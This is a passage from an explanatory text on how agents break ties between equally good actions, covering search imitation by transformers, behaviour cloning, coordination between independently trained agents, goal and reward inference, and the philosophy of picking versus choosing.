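An observer with enough examples can do better than this default, because a tie-breaking rule leaves a pattern in the paths. Lehnert and colleagues showed this by training transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on mazes solved by two versions of A* search. One version broke ties in a fixed way, so each maze had only one search record and one path. The other broke ties at random.

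Some of the transformers learned to write out the whole search before giving the path. After training on the fixed version, they reproduced the search without error for more than 90% of new mazes, even though their answers were often thousands of symbols long. They could do this only if they had learned the program's tie-breaking rule, which the training data never stated.

Lehnert and colleagues couldn't require an exact match for the random version, so they sampled 64 answers per maze and counted the maze as solved if any of them contained an optimal path. This avoids penalising a model for choosing a different optimal path, but the test is lenient. A model with a 5% chance of finding an optimal path on each attempt would pass about 96% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁴).

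Random tie-breaking also let the researchers improve the search, because a model that had learned to imitate it could produce several different searches for the same puzzle. For Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the researchers sampled 32 searches per training puzzle, kept the shortest if it ended in an optimal plan, and trained the model further on the results. After three rounds, the model, called Searchformer, needed 26.8% fewer search steps on average than the A* program it had originally imitated.

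Inconsistent tie-breaking in the training data can have a large effect on predictions. Maze-Hard contains only 1,000 training mazes, so the code for the Tiny Recursive Model created more by rotating and reflecting them, along with their stored paths. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda point out in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) that a transformed path is still a shortest path but may not be the one the original search would have chosen. For example, if we reflect the grid from the running example across its diagonal, a path that goes right first becomes one that goes up first. The training examples then follow a mixture of tie-breaking rules, while the test answers all follow the original rule.

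The model's exact-match accuracy was 84.6% without the extra mazes and 11.7% with them. Glass and colleagues then recomputed the path for every transformed maze using the original rule, which made the labels consistent about ties. With these labels, the extra mazes improved accuracy, to 94.5% for the best saved version of the model.

The score of 11.7% counts a valid path as wrong if it broke ties differently, so it doesn't measure how many mazes the model failed to solve. But the mixed labels may have caused real failures too. The model predicts for each cell whether it belongs to the path, and the most likely answers for the individual cells may not form a path. On the running grid, if all 20 routes are equally likely, (2,2) and (3,3) each have a 60% probability of being on the path. A route through both must also include (2,3) or (3,2), which each have a probability of only 45%. A network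 that marks only cells with a probability above 50% would mark (2,2) and (3,3) and leave a gap between them.

### Why averaging left and right fails

A similar failure occurs when a robot learns from people who go around an obstacle on different sides. In behaviour cloning, a program learns to copy the actions in a set of demonstrations. Suppose half of the demonstrations steer left, which we write as −1, and half steer right, written as +1. If the program can output only one steering value x and tries to minimise the squared error, its average error is

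½(x + 1)² + ½(x − 1)² = x² + 1

The average error is lowest at x = 0, which takes the robot straight into the obstacle. Steering fully left or fully right would avoid the collision but has an average error of 2, so training pushes the program away from both correct answers. Having more demonstrations of one direction doesn't necessarily help. If 80% go right, the average error is lowest at x = 0.6, which may be too weak a turn to clear the obstacle.

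This is consistent with the earlier result that any mixture of tied actions is optimal in a finite discounted MDP, because that result is about mixing probabilities. If steering fully left and steering fully right are tied, a robot that tosses a coin to choose between them is still optimal, but one that steers halfway between them takes a third action, which may be worse than either. The same thing happens on the running grid if we put a pillar in the four middle cells, which leaves only the two routes along the edges as shortest paths. After three steps, one is at (4,1) and the other at (1,4), and their average position, (2.5, 2.5), is inside the pillar.

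*Manipulate by Seeing* (2023) tested this with a robot that had to push a block past an obstacle, using 100 demonstrations, half on each side. Behaviour cloning learned to push the block straight ahead, as the calculation predicts. The paper's own method chose one side by estimating how close each possible next state was to the goal. In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026), cloning with a single predicted action also produced paths between the valid ones, and it failed every run on four artificial tasks.

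The argument depends on the middle course being bad, which researchers can check. *Quantile Head for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this with a robot that had to put a can of soup in a basket. Demonstrations that went around an obstacle to the left and to the right both succeeded, but a straight approach failed and touched the obstacle in 179 of its 475 steps.

Averaging is harder to identify as the cause of failure in more realistic tasks. In *Learning Navigation from Multimodal Demonstrations with Geometric Candidate Modes* (2026), two methods that predict one action at a time collided in 56–85% of navigation trials. The paper says averaging fits these results but does not prove that it caused each collision. Two other methods, which can represent several actions for the same situation, also collided in at least 80% of trials on unfamiliar maps, so averaging can't be the whole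 explanation.

A program that can represent paths on both sides of an obstacle may still fail if it switches between them. Suppose a robot moves one unit forward and one unit left or right at each step, and must be at least four units off centre after six steps to clear the obstacle. If it picks a side at random once and keeps to it, it ends six units off centre and always clears the obstacle, but if it picks again at every step, its sideways moves partly cancel and it clears the obstacle only 22% of the time. The robot can switch sides like this when its inputs don't show which way it has already started to go. The navigation paper's method first selects a route and then predicts an action for that route only. It collided in 2.6% of trials on unfamiliar maps.

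### How people and language models choose

Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, compared how people and language models choose between equally good answers. They recruited 521 people in the United States and tested three commercial models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, a hundred times on each puzzle. The main set had 100 puzzles of five types, including 20 mazes where the task was to find a shortest path. Each puzzle had three to eight correct solutions.

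The researchers measured the spread of correct answers with normalised entropy, which is the uncertainty in bits divided by its maximum for that puzzle. A value of 0 means everyone gave the same answer, and 1 means all correct answers were equally common.

| Puzzle | People | GPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Arithmetic | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
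| Sudoku | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

In a maze with four shortest paths, a value of 0.68 corresponds to 1.36 bits, about as much uncertainty as an even choice between 2.6 paths. Claude's value of 0.39 corresponds to an even choice between 1.7 paths. Both people and models therefore favour some shortest paths over others, and an observer who knew these preferences could predict their choices better than chance.

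The human answers come from many people, whereas each model's answers come from repeated runs of the same system, so the figures don't show that an individual person is less predictable than a model. If half the population always went right first and the other half always went up first, the pooled answers would look like coin tosses, even though each person would be completely predictable. The study is therefore better evidence about predicting a stranger than about predicting someone whose habits we know.

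A model's preferences may also change with how a puzzle is presented. When Wang and colleagues reflected Sudoku and Minesweeper boards or highlighted some cells, the models' choices changed considerably, although the correct answers stayed the same. People were less sensitive to highlighting than the models were, but more influenced by a related puzzle they had just solved. Asking the models to answer like a human did not consistently make their choices more like people's. A record of how often a model chose each path is therefore useful for predicting its behaviour on the same maze, but perhaps less useful if the maze is rotated.

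### Partners who have to predict each other

So far, the agent's return has not depended on the observer's prediction. When two agents have to coordinate, each agent's best action depends on what it expects the other to do, and a tie that is harmless for a single agent can lead to failure.

In the lever game from the discussion of symmetry, for example, two players are rewarded only if they choose the same lever. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and one gives 0.9. Two strangers do best to choose the 0.9 lever, but teams trained together settle on one of the others.

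Hu and colleagues wanted agents from separate training runs to cooperate the first time they meet, a problem known as zero-shot coordination. Their method, other-play, trains each agent with a partner that uses a randomly relabelled version of the same team's policy. If Φ is the set of symmetries of the game and J is the average return of two partners, other-play maximises

J_OP(π) = E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))], with φ drawn uniformly from Φ

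In the lever game, relabelling can swap any two levers that pay 1, so a policy of always choosing a particular one of them scores 1/9 on average. No relabelling can change which lever pays 0.9, so always choosing that lever scores 0.9. Other-play therefore selects the 0.9 lever, which works with a stranger but scores less than the 1 that familiar partners could get.

The researchers also tested other-play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see their partner's cards but not their own. The maximum score is 25, and swapping the card colours leaves the game unchanged. The table shows agents' average scores when paired with their training partners and with agents from separate runs of the same method. In the auxiliary task, agents also learned to predict whether their cards were playable.

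| Training method | Training partner | Separately trained partner |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Auxiliary task and other-play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Agents scored nearly the same with their training partners, so those scores were almost no use for predicting how well an agent would work with a stranger. Other-play greatly improved scores with strangers, but so did the auxiliary task, which doesn't use the game's symmetries.

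Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with each of two agents. They averaged 15.75 points with an agent trained with other-play and the auxiliary task, and 9.15 with an existing self-play agent. Across 20 pairs of games played with the same deck, the other-play agent did better in 15 and worse in three. The result is encouraging, but the sample was small, and the agents came from different training projects, so other-play may not explain the whole difference.

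### When other-play has ties of its own

Other-play solves the lever game because only one lever has no equivalent. But several policies may tie for the best other-play score. Suppose two agents on the running grid each choose a shortest route without seeing each other, and they earn 1 if their routes match and 0 otherwise. The only symmetry is the reflection in the diagonal, which turns each route into a different one. A team that settles on one route will therefore match its relabelled partner half the time. This is the best other-play score, but all 20 routes achieve it. If two designers use other-play separately and each gets a random route, their agents will match only one time in 20, which is no better than guessing.

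Hu and colleagues offered a proof that other-play was the best method for both partners to use. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) showed that the proof relied on an unstated assumption that only one policy has the highest other-play score. The paper gave a counterexample with two levers and two rounds. In each round, the players earn 1 if they choose the same lever and lose 1 if they don't. After the first round, each player sees what the other chose.

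The players can't do better than guess in the first round, which gives an average reward of 0. If they happen to match, they can coordinate in the second round by both repeating their choice or both switching to the other lever. Neither rule mentions the name of a lever, so relabelling doesn't affect it. If they don't match, they are in the same position as before and can only guess again. Both rules therefore have an average total of

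0 + ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5

and both are optimal under other-play. But if one player repeats and the other switches, they always fail after a successful first round, and the average total is −0.5. If each designer's training run is equally likely to produce either rule, the overall average is 0, so the players gain nothing from having seen the first round.

Treutlein and colleagues suggest that this may also explain some of the Hanabi results. Agents trained with basic other-play scored over eight points lower with agents they had not trained with than with their training partners. They thought other-play might have several incompatible optima in Hanabi, in which case better training alone would not close the gap.

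Their remedy is a tie-breaking function. Each designer trains several teams with other-play, uses the function to score each team's policy, and keeps the policy with the highest score. If all designers use the same function, they will tend to keep compatible policies. The function can't use the names of levers, because different designers may label them differently. It first replaces each label in a game with the order in which it first appeared, counting from 0. A player who chooses lever 7 twice and one who chooses lever 3 twice both produce the record 0, 0, while a player who switches produces 0, 1. A neural network with fixed random weights then turns each record into a number, and the policy's score is the average of these numbers over many games.

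The method works only if each designer has trained at least one team of the preferred kind. In the two-round game, if the two rules are equally likely, a designer who trains K teams misses the preferred one with probability 1/2^K. The average reward with a stranger is then

0.5 × (1 − 2/2^K)²

which is 0 for one team, 0.38 for four and 0.49 for eight. In experiments with up to 32 teams per designer, the method came close to the theoretical maximum. Treutlein and colleagues also proved that other-play with a suitable tie-breaking function is optimal for their formal version of the problem, in which designers share a learning method but not the labels of actions and observations.

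They nevertheless reject this as a satisfactory solution to zero-shot coordination, because the goal was to find agents that can cooperate without arbitrary prior agreements, and agreeing on the random weights of a neural network is such an agreement. The approach may be practical if a central authority can recommend one function to every designer, but it doesn't help an agent that meets a person who has never heard of the function. A less arbitrary principle, such as preferring simple rules, might lead both players to repeat a successful choice.

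Treutlein and colleagues therefore propose letting designers agree on general ideas for a learning method but not on random seeds, parameters or code. They acknowledge that the boundary between a general idea and an implementation detail is vague, which makes this version of the problem hard to state mathematically.

In some games, even a good tie-breaking principle would not be enough. Treutlein and colleagues give an example in which one player has an unrelated task in a third round, which makes the two players distinguishable. Under other-play, this difference determines which player changes levers if they fail to match in the first round. That earns more than guessing again, but the choice of player is arbitrary. If two designers choose different players, either both players change levers or neither does, and they fail again. Treutlein and colleagues would prefer both players to choose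 at random after a failure, but tie-breaking can't select that policy because its other-play score is lower than those of the tied policies.

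## What a chosen path reveals about an agent's goals and reasons

Observers often see part of a route and want to know where the agent is going. Suppose the running grid has two possible goals, the usual one in the top-right corner and another in the bottom-right, and an agent is equally likely to be heading for either. It has moved right three times and is now in the bottom-right corner, (4,1). We haven't seen whether it stops there.

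Bayes' rule compares how probable the observed moves are under each goal. An optimal agent heading for the bottom-right corner has only one shortest route, so it makes these moves with probability 1. Let q be the probability that an agent heading for the top-right corner makes them. Then

P(bottom-right | three moves right) = 1 / (1 + q)

The value of q depends entirely on how the agent breaks ties.

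| Tie-breaking rule | q | Probability of the bottom-right goal |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform over paths | 1/20 | 20/21 |
| Uniform over actions | 1/8 | 8/9 |
| Right first | 1 | 1/2 |
| Up first | 0 | 1 |

Depending on how the agent breaks ties, the same three moves can therefore be no evidence about the goal or identify it with certainty. If every agent actually goes right first, an observer who assumes that all paths are equally likely will be 95% sure of the bottom-right goal and wrong half the time.

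Watching the same three moves again may not help. Suppose the observer thinks the agent is equally likely to choose uniformly among paths or to go right first. After one run, the probability of the bottom-right goal is 0.66. After ten identical runs towards the same goal, it is only 0.67, because the repetition rules out a random agent heading for the top-right corner but not a right-first agent heading there. Seeing the fourth move would reveal the goal.

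### Allowing for mistakes

The calculation so far assumes that the agent never makes a mistake. If it had moved left even once, both goals would have a probability of zero. The usual solution is a noisy-choice model, in which better actions are more likely but any action is possible:

P(a | s) = e^{βQ*(s, a)} / Σ e^{βQ*(s, b)}

The sum runs over all actions b available in s, and β sets how reliably the agent picks the best ones. At β = 0, the agent moves at random, so its three moves give no evidence about its goal. The probability of the bottom-right goal rises to 0.77 at β = 1 and 0.86 at β = 2. As β grows without limit, the agent stops making mistakes and divides its choices equally between tied actions, so the probability approaches 8/9. The model therefore treats an optimal agent as uniform over actions, and no value of β gives 20/21.

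*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) tested whether this kind of model matches people's judgments. Sixteen participants watched a dot move through a maze with three marked goals and rated how likely each goal was. They gave two goals similar ratings while the dot followed a path that was about equally short for both. They also used the route that the dot didn't take as evidence. If the dot went around a wall when a gap in it offered a shortcut to one goal, they lowered their rating for that goal before the dot had turned towards another.

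A model in which the agent can change its goal along the way correlated at 0.97 with people's ratings, compared with 0.82 for a model with a fixed goal. A simple rule based only on the latest move did nearly as well, at 0.96. It failed mainly when the latest move fitted two goals but the earlier route favoured one of them.

This is good evidence about how people infer goals in simple mazes, but a weak test of the assumption about ties, because the dot could move diagonally, which removes many ties. With diagonal moves of length √2, the running example's grid would have only one shortest route to the top-right corner. A goal three columns across and one row up would still have three shortest routes, because the diagonal move could come first, second or third.

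Baker and colleagues also point out that any behaviour fits infinitely many goals, because an observer can always add subgoals along the route. An agent that goes right three times and then up three times might be following a right-first rule, or it might want to visit (4,1) on its way to the top-right corner. Passing through (4,1) adds no steps, so we can't distinguish these explanations by watching more runs from the same start.

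Changing the starting point can distinguish a right-first agent from one that wants to visit (4,1) first. From (1,3), the right-first agent reaches the top-right corner in four steps, while the other takes eight. In another experiment by Baker and colleagues, 23 people watched an agent's earlier journeys and judged which path it would take from a new start. Participants inferred a subgoal more strongly when visiting it required a longer detour, and when the agent visited it from several starting points.

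### When a recogniser ignores the number of routes

A program can also infer goals by calling an ordinary planner. *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010) improved on a method the pair had published a year earlier, which kept every goal that had at least one optimal plan compatible with the observed actions. That method could not rank the goals it kept, and it rejected the true goal if the agent had made a mistake.

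The new method runs the planner twice for each goal G. One run finds the lowest cost c(G, O) of a plan that includes the observed actions O, and the other finds the lowest cost c(G, not O) of a plan that doesn't. The difference determines how likely the observations are:

P(O | G) / P(not O | G) = e^{−β[c(G, O) − c(G, not O)]}

On the running grid, a plan for the top-right goal costs 6 whether or not it begins with the three observed moves. The ratio is therefore 1, and the method gives these moves a probability of 1/2. A plan for the bottom-right goal costs 3 with these moves and 5 without them, since the lowest-cost alternative goes up, right three times and back down. With a large β, the observed moves have a probability close to 1 given this goal, so the probability of the bottom-right goal is about 2/3.

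This is well below 8/9 or 20/21 because the method compares only the lowest-cost plan of each kind, so it counts the 19 other shortest routes to the top-right corner as one. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge that if a goal has four plans of equal cost and only one fits the observations, their method assigns equal probability to a match and a mismatch, although a mismatch should be three times as likely. They consider this a reasonable approximation when the lowest-cost plans of the two kinds are unique or have different costs. The top-right goal on the running grid meets neither condition.

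The method performed well in tests on six kinds of planning problem. With an optimal planner and half of the agent's actions visible, it always ranked the true goal as most likely, though sometimes in a tie with other goals. In a block-stacking task with 20 possible goals, an average of 2.2 goals tied for first place.

### Rewards that explain the same behaviour

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an observer tries to infer the agent's whole reward function instead of choosing from a list of goals. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the set of all rewards under which a given policy is optimal. This set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal under it (The Gradient, *Learning from humans*). The observer therefore needs further rules to select a more informative reward.

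One of Ng and Russell's rules favours rewards that give the observed policy the largest total margin, which is the difference in value between the observed action and the best alternative, summed over all states. This can make a tie-breaking habit look like a preference. Suppose the observer sees a right-first policy on the running grid. Under the true reward of −1 per step, "right" ties with "up" in nine cells, and each of the other six cells before the goal has a margin of 1, for a total of 6. Now add 0.01 × (column − row) to the reward for each step, where column and row are those of the cell the step ends in. The policy is still optimal, but "right" now beats "up" in all nine cells and the total margin rises to 6.36. The rule therefore ranks this false reward above the true one.

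Maximum-entropy IRL, introduced by Ziebart and colleagues in 2008, instead assumes that when moves are deterministic, the agent takes each path with probability proportional to e^{return/τ}. At a low temperature τ, the agent is therefore about equally likely to take any of the optimal paths.

If the agent is really uniform over actions, this assumption can also produce a false preference. Such an agent takes each of the two edge routes on the running grid with probability 1/8. A maximum-entropy observer expects 1/20 and needs a reward that explains the difference. Suppose the observer considers only the 20 shortest routes and allows for a bonus b in the top-left and bottom-right corners. Each edge route passes through one of these corners, and the other 18 routes pass through neither. To match the observed frequencies, we need

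e^{b/τ} / (2e^{b/τ} + 18) = 1/8

which gives b = τ log 3, or about 0.11 at τ = 0.1. The observer would infer that the agent likes corners when it is only tossing a coin at each tie.

### What observers can recover about a reward

Even with unlimited data and a correct model of the agent, an observer may be unable to identify the reward. How much they can learn about it depends on whether they see one optimal policy, all the optimal policies, or a noisy policy where the probability of a mistake depends on how much reward it loses.

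A single deterministic policy shows only that each chosen action is at least as good as the alternatives. If the agent goes right, we can't tell whether "up" was equally good, slightly worse or disastrous. Random mistakes don't necessarily tell us more. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that an agent that usually takes the best action but sometimes moves at random still reveals only which action is best. It tries a disastrous action as often as a slightly worse one.

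An observer who knows every optimal policy also knows which actions tie. On the running grid, the ties rule out the zero reward, under which all four moves would tie everywhere, and the false reward based on column and row numbers. Suppose the reward depends only on the cell the agent enters. From (2,1), "up, right" and "right, up" both lead to (3,2), and both can be part of an optimal route. The only difference is whether the agent enters (2,2) or (3,1) on the way, so those two cells must have the same reward. Repeating this argument for all nine ties shows that cells at the same distance from the start must have the same reward.

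The rewards can still differ between distances, so entering a cell might give a reward of −1 on the first step and −5 on the second. As long as entering any cell has a negative reward, the same 512 deterministic policies are optimal.

An observer can see all the tied actions only if the agent takes them. An agent that chooses uniformly among tied actions will eventually take them all, given enough runs from enough starting cells, but a right-first agent never will.

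A noisy agent can reveal more than a noiseless one, because how often it takes each action depends on that action's value. Suppose an agent receives an entropy bonus with a known temperature of 1. If it goes up 50.5% of the time and right 49.5%, the value of "up" is higher by log(0.505/0.495), or 0.02. A noiseless agent would always go up, whether the difference was 0.02 or 2.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe all the rewards that lead to a given entropy-regularised policy. If we rearrange the formula for the soft action value, we get

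r(s, a) = τ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

For any choice of state values V(s), the formula gives a reward that explains the policy. The terms containing V have the same form as potential-based shaping, so a noisy policy in one environment identifies the reward except for a shaping term.

Cao and colleagues remove this remaining freedom by using behaviour under the same reward in two settings with different discount factors or sufficiently different transition probabilities. A shaping term that cancels with γ = 0.9 generally doesn't cancel with γ = 0.5, so the second policy rules out most of the rewards that fit the first. Different transition probabilities help because the reward here depends only on the state and action. If "right" leads to a different cell in the second setting, its old shaping term no longer matches the change in potential.

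The observer can then recover the reward up to a constant. Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change which policy is best in a task that never ends, but it can on the running grid, where the task ends at the goal. Adding 2 to every reward there would turn the −1 per step into 1, and the agent would do better to wander forever.

These results assume that the observer knows the policy exactly. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies how errors in the estimated policy carry over into the estimated reward. Rare actions are a particular problem because the formula uses the logarithm of their probability. If an agent takes an action twice rather than once in 1,000 visits to a state, the estimate of τ log π(a | s) rises by τ log 2, although the difference could easily be due to chance.

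### Using ties to make goals clear

An agent can help an observer by choosing tied actions that reveal its goal. With the two goals on the running grid, "up" is never a best first move towards the bottom-right corner. An agent heading for the top-right corner can therefore reveal its goal on the first step by going up. Going up adds no steps, because ten of its 20 shortest routes begin that way. If it goes right first, an observer may remain unsure for three steps.

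In robotics, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished predictable from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal expects, and legible if it lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly. A robot reaching for the right-hand cup of two might swing its arm further to the right than necessary, which makes its goal clearer but its path less direct. When several paths tie for best, the robot can choose the most legible one without taking a longer route.

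*Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, by Persiani and Hellström, extends this idea to general planning tasks. Its method searches for plans that show an observer most clearly which of the candidate goals the agent has. This requires a model of the observer, who may not know which moves are available or may expect a different tie-breaking rule.

A known tie-breaking rule can also make other agents' goals clearer. An agent heading for the bottom-right corner has only one shortest path, so it can't signal its goal without taking extra steps. After its first move right, an observer who assumes that agents choose uniformly among shortest paths gives the bottom-right goal a probability of only 2/3. If the observer knows that every agent heading for the top-right corner goes up first, the same move identifies the bottom-right goal. An agent can also use a tie to hide its goal,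 for example by heading for the top-right corner along the bottom row, which takes no extra steps.

We can also change the environment instead of the agent. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014) introduced goal recognition design, which alters a task so that an agent has to reveal its goal sooner. They measure the most steps an optimal agent can take before its actions rule out every other goal. With the two goals on the running grid, the maximum is three, because the agent can follow the bottom row to the corner.

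Walls between the first and second rows in columns 2, 3 and 4 reduce the measure to zero. An agent heading for the top-right corner then has to go up first, while one heading for the bottom-right still has to go right. The shortest routes to these corners still take six and three steps, respectively, and half of the tied routes to the top-right corner remain. The measure covers the worst case, so it works for any tie-breaking rule, but it assumes that the agent is optimal.

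### Did it prefer to go right?

When we see an agent go right, it is tempting to conclude that it preferred going right. The argument might run as follows:

1. The agent went right.
2. It could have gone up instead.
3. An agent takes one available option instead of another only if it prefers it.
4. Therefore, the agent preferred going right to going up.

We may be wrong about the first premise if we see only where the agent ends up. On a slippery grid, it might have tried to go up and slipped. The second premise can fail if there is a wall we can't see. The agent might also have wrongly believed there was a wall, in which case its move is evidence of its beliefs as well as its preferences.

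The third premise fails whenever the options tie. The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished picking from choosing in their 1977 paper "Picking and Choosing". A person chooses among options when the act is "determined by the differences in one's preferences over them" (quoted in Sunstein, *Picking vs. Choosing*). Picking is taking one option while being indifferent between them.

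Ullmann-Margalit's *Opting* gives the example of a bowl of identical sweets from which you may take only one. You have a reason to take a sweet, because you would rather have one than none, but no reason to take one sweet instead of another. Similarly, an agent at the start of the grid in the running example has a reason to go up or right instead of left, but the reward gives it no reason to go right instead of up.

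Ullmann-Margalit adds that picking can have serious consequences. A doctor with one dose of a drug and two patients with equally strong claims to it might have to pick, even though the result matters greatly to both patients. So we can't tell from the stakes whether someone had a reason for taking one option over the other.

Some economists deny that anyone can act while indifferent. *Must Austrians Embrace Indifference* quotes Murray Rothbard's argument that a person who is indifferent between two alternatives cannot choose between them, so action can never demonstrate indifference. *Choice and Indifference* (2010) replies that this view is incompatible with decision problems that have several optimal actions.

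The running grid supports the reply. We can inspect the program and see that it gives both moves a value of −6 and takes "right" because "right" comes first in a list. A defender of Rothbard could call this a preference for "right", but "preference" would then mean only that the agent took that option. We usually expect an agent to be willing to give up something for what it prefers, and this agent would not accept any reduction in reward to go right.

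Rothbard is correct that a single action cannot demonstrate indifference, since an agent that goes right may strictly prefer right or be indifferent between right and up. Changing the rewards slightly tells us more. If adding 0.01 to the reward for going up makes the agent go up, then it had preferred going right by at most 0.01. A smaller bonus that still changed its choice would give a tighter limit, but could never prove an exact tie.

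The same test can separate ties from some other difficult decisions. *Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* (2025) discusses "hard cases", in which reasons support each option but don't settle which one to choose. Someone torn between careers in law and music might remain torn if the law firm offered an extra $100 a year. If the two careers had been exactly tied, the extra money should have settled the decision.

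Picking still has an explanation. *The Concept of Picking* argues that when reasons fail to single out one option, the agent has to rely on "a causal process unrelated to reasons". For the right-first agent, that process is the order of a list. At the start, the agent went right instead of left because going left would have wasted a step against the wall, but it went right instead of up only because right comes before up in the list.

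A tie in reward doesn't prove that the agent was picking arbitrarily. It might go up to make its goal clear to an observer or because its designer included a second objective. People may also see a reason where none exists. An observer who assumes that AlphaGo cares about its winning margin may think a move that gives up points is an error. If we know what an optimal agent believed and could do, seeing it go right shows only that it didn't value "up" more highly than "right".

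### Identical behaviour with different internal rules

Two programs can make the same moves for different reasons. One might go right until it reaches the last column and then go up. Another might go right while more than three steps remain and then go up. From the start of the running example's grid, both take the route along the bottom and right edges. From the top-left corner, where three steps remain, the first goes right towards the goal and the second goes up into the wall.

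Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) looked for such differences in neural networks in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*. The term "Rashomon effect" comes from classification research, where models can make the same predictions while relying on different features of the data. In their experiment, a simulated taxi had to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. They calculated an optimal policy and trained 100 networks to copy it, using the same data but different random starting weights.

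Comparing a few runs could have missed differences between the networks, because the passengers' locations were random. Gross and colleagues therefore used a program that followed every possible outcome and recorded each network's action in every state it could reach. The 100 networks fell into ten groups, with identical behaviour within each group. The largest group contained 82 networks, all of which were certain to complete the five jobs.

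For each network, the researchers then ranked ten input features by how strongly small changes in them affected its output. The rankings differed within the group of 82. For example, fuel came second for some networks and the taxi's horizontal position came second for others. Gross and colleagues conclude that the same behaviour can have several equally valid explanations, which makes it hard to know which one to trust.

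Optimal policies that tie in reward usually take different actions or visit different states, so a change in the reward can separate them, as the penalty in (2,2) did on the running grid. The 82 networks, by contrast, take the same actions in the same states with the same probabilities, so they earn equal returns under any reward based on states and actions. To tell them apart by their behaviour, we have to put them in new situations, as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin in CoinRun.

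Gross and colleagues did this with five of the networks by increasing the number of jobs. The table shows each network's probability of completing all the jobs.

| Network | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 or 10 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0 | 0 |

A majority vote among the five networks always completed exactly seven of the ten jobs. The researchers also considered a policy that could take any action chosen by at least one of the five. Choosing the right one of these actions in every state was enough to complete all ten jobs, but finding it required a calculation with a model of the longer task, in addition to the networks' votes.

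The experiment shows that networks that behave identically on five jobs can differ on six or more, but it doesn't establish that the differences in feature rankings caused the failures. Gross and colleagues left the connection between particular rankings and particular changes in the task to future work, and they did not test whether networks with the same ranking would fail in the same way.
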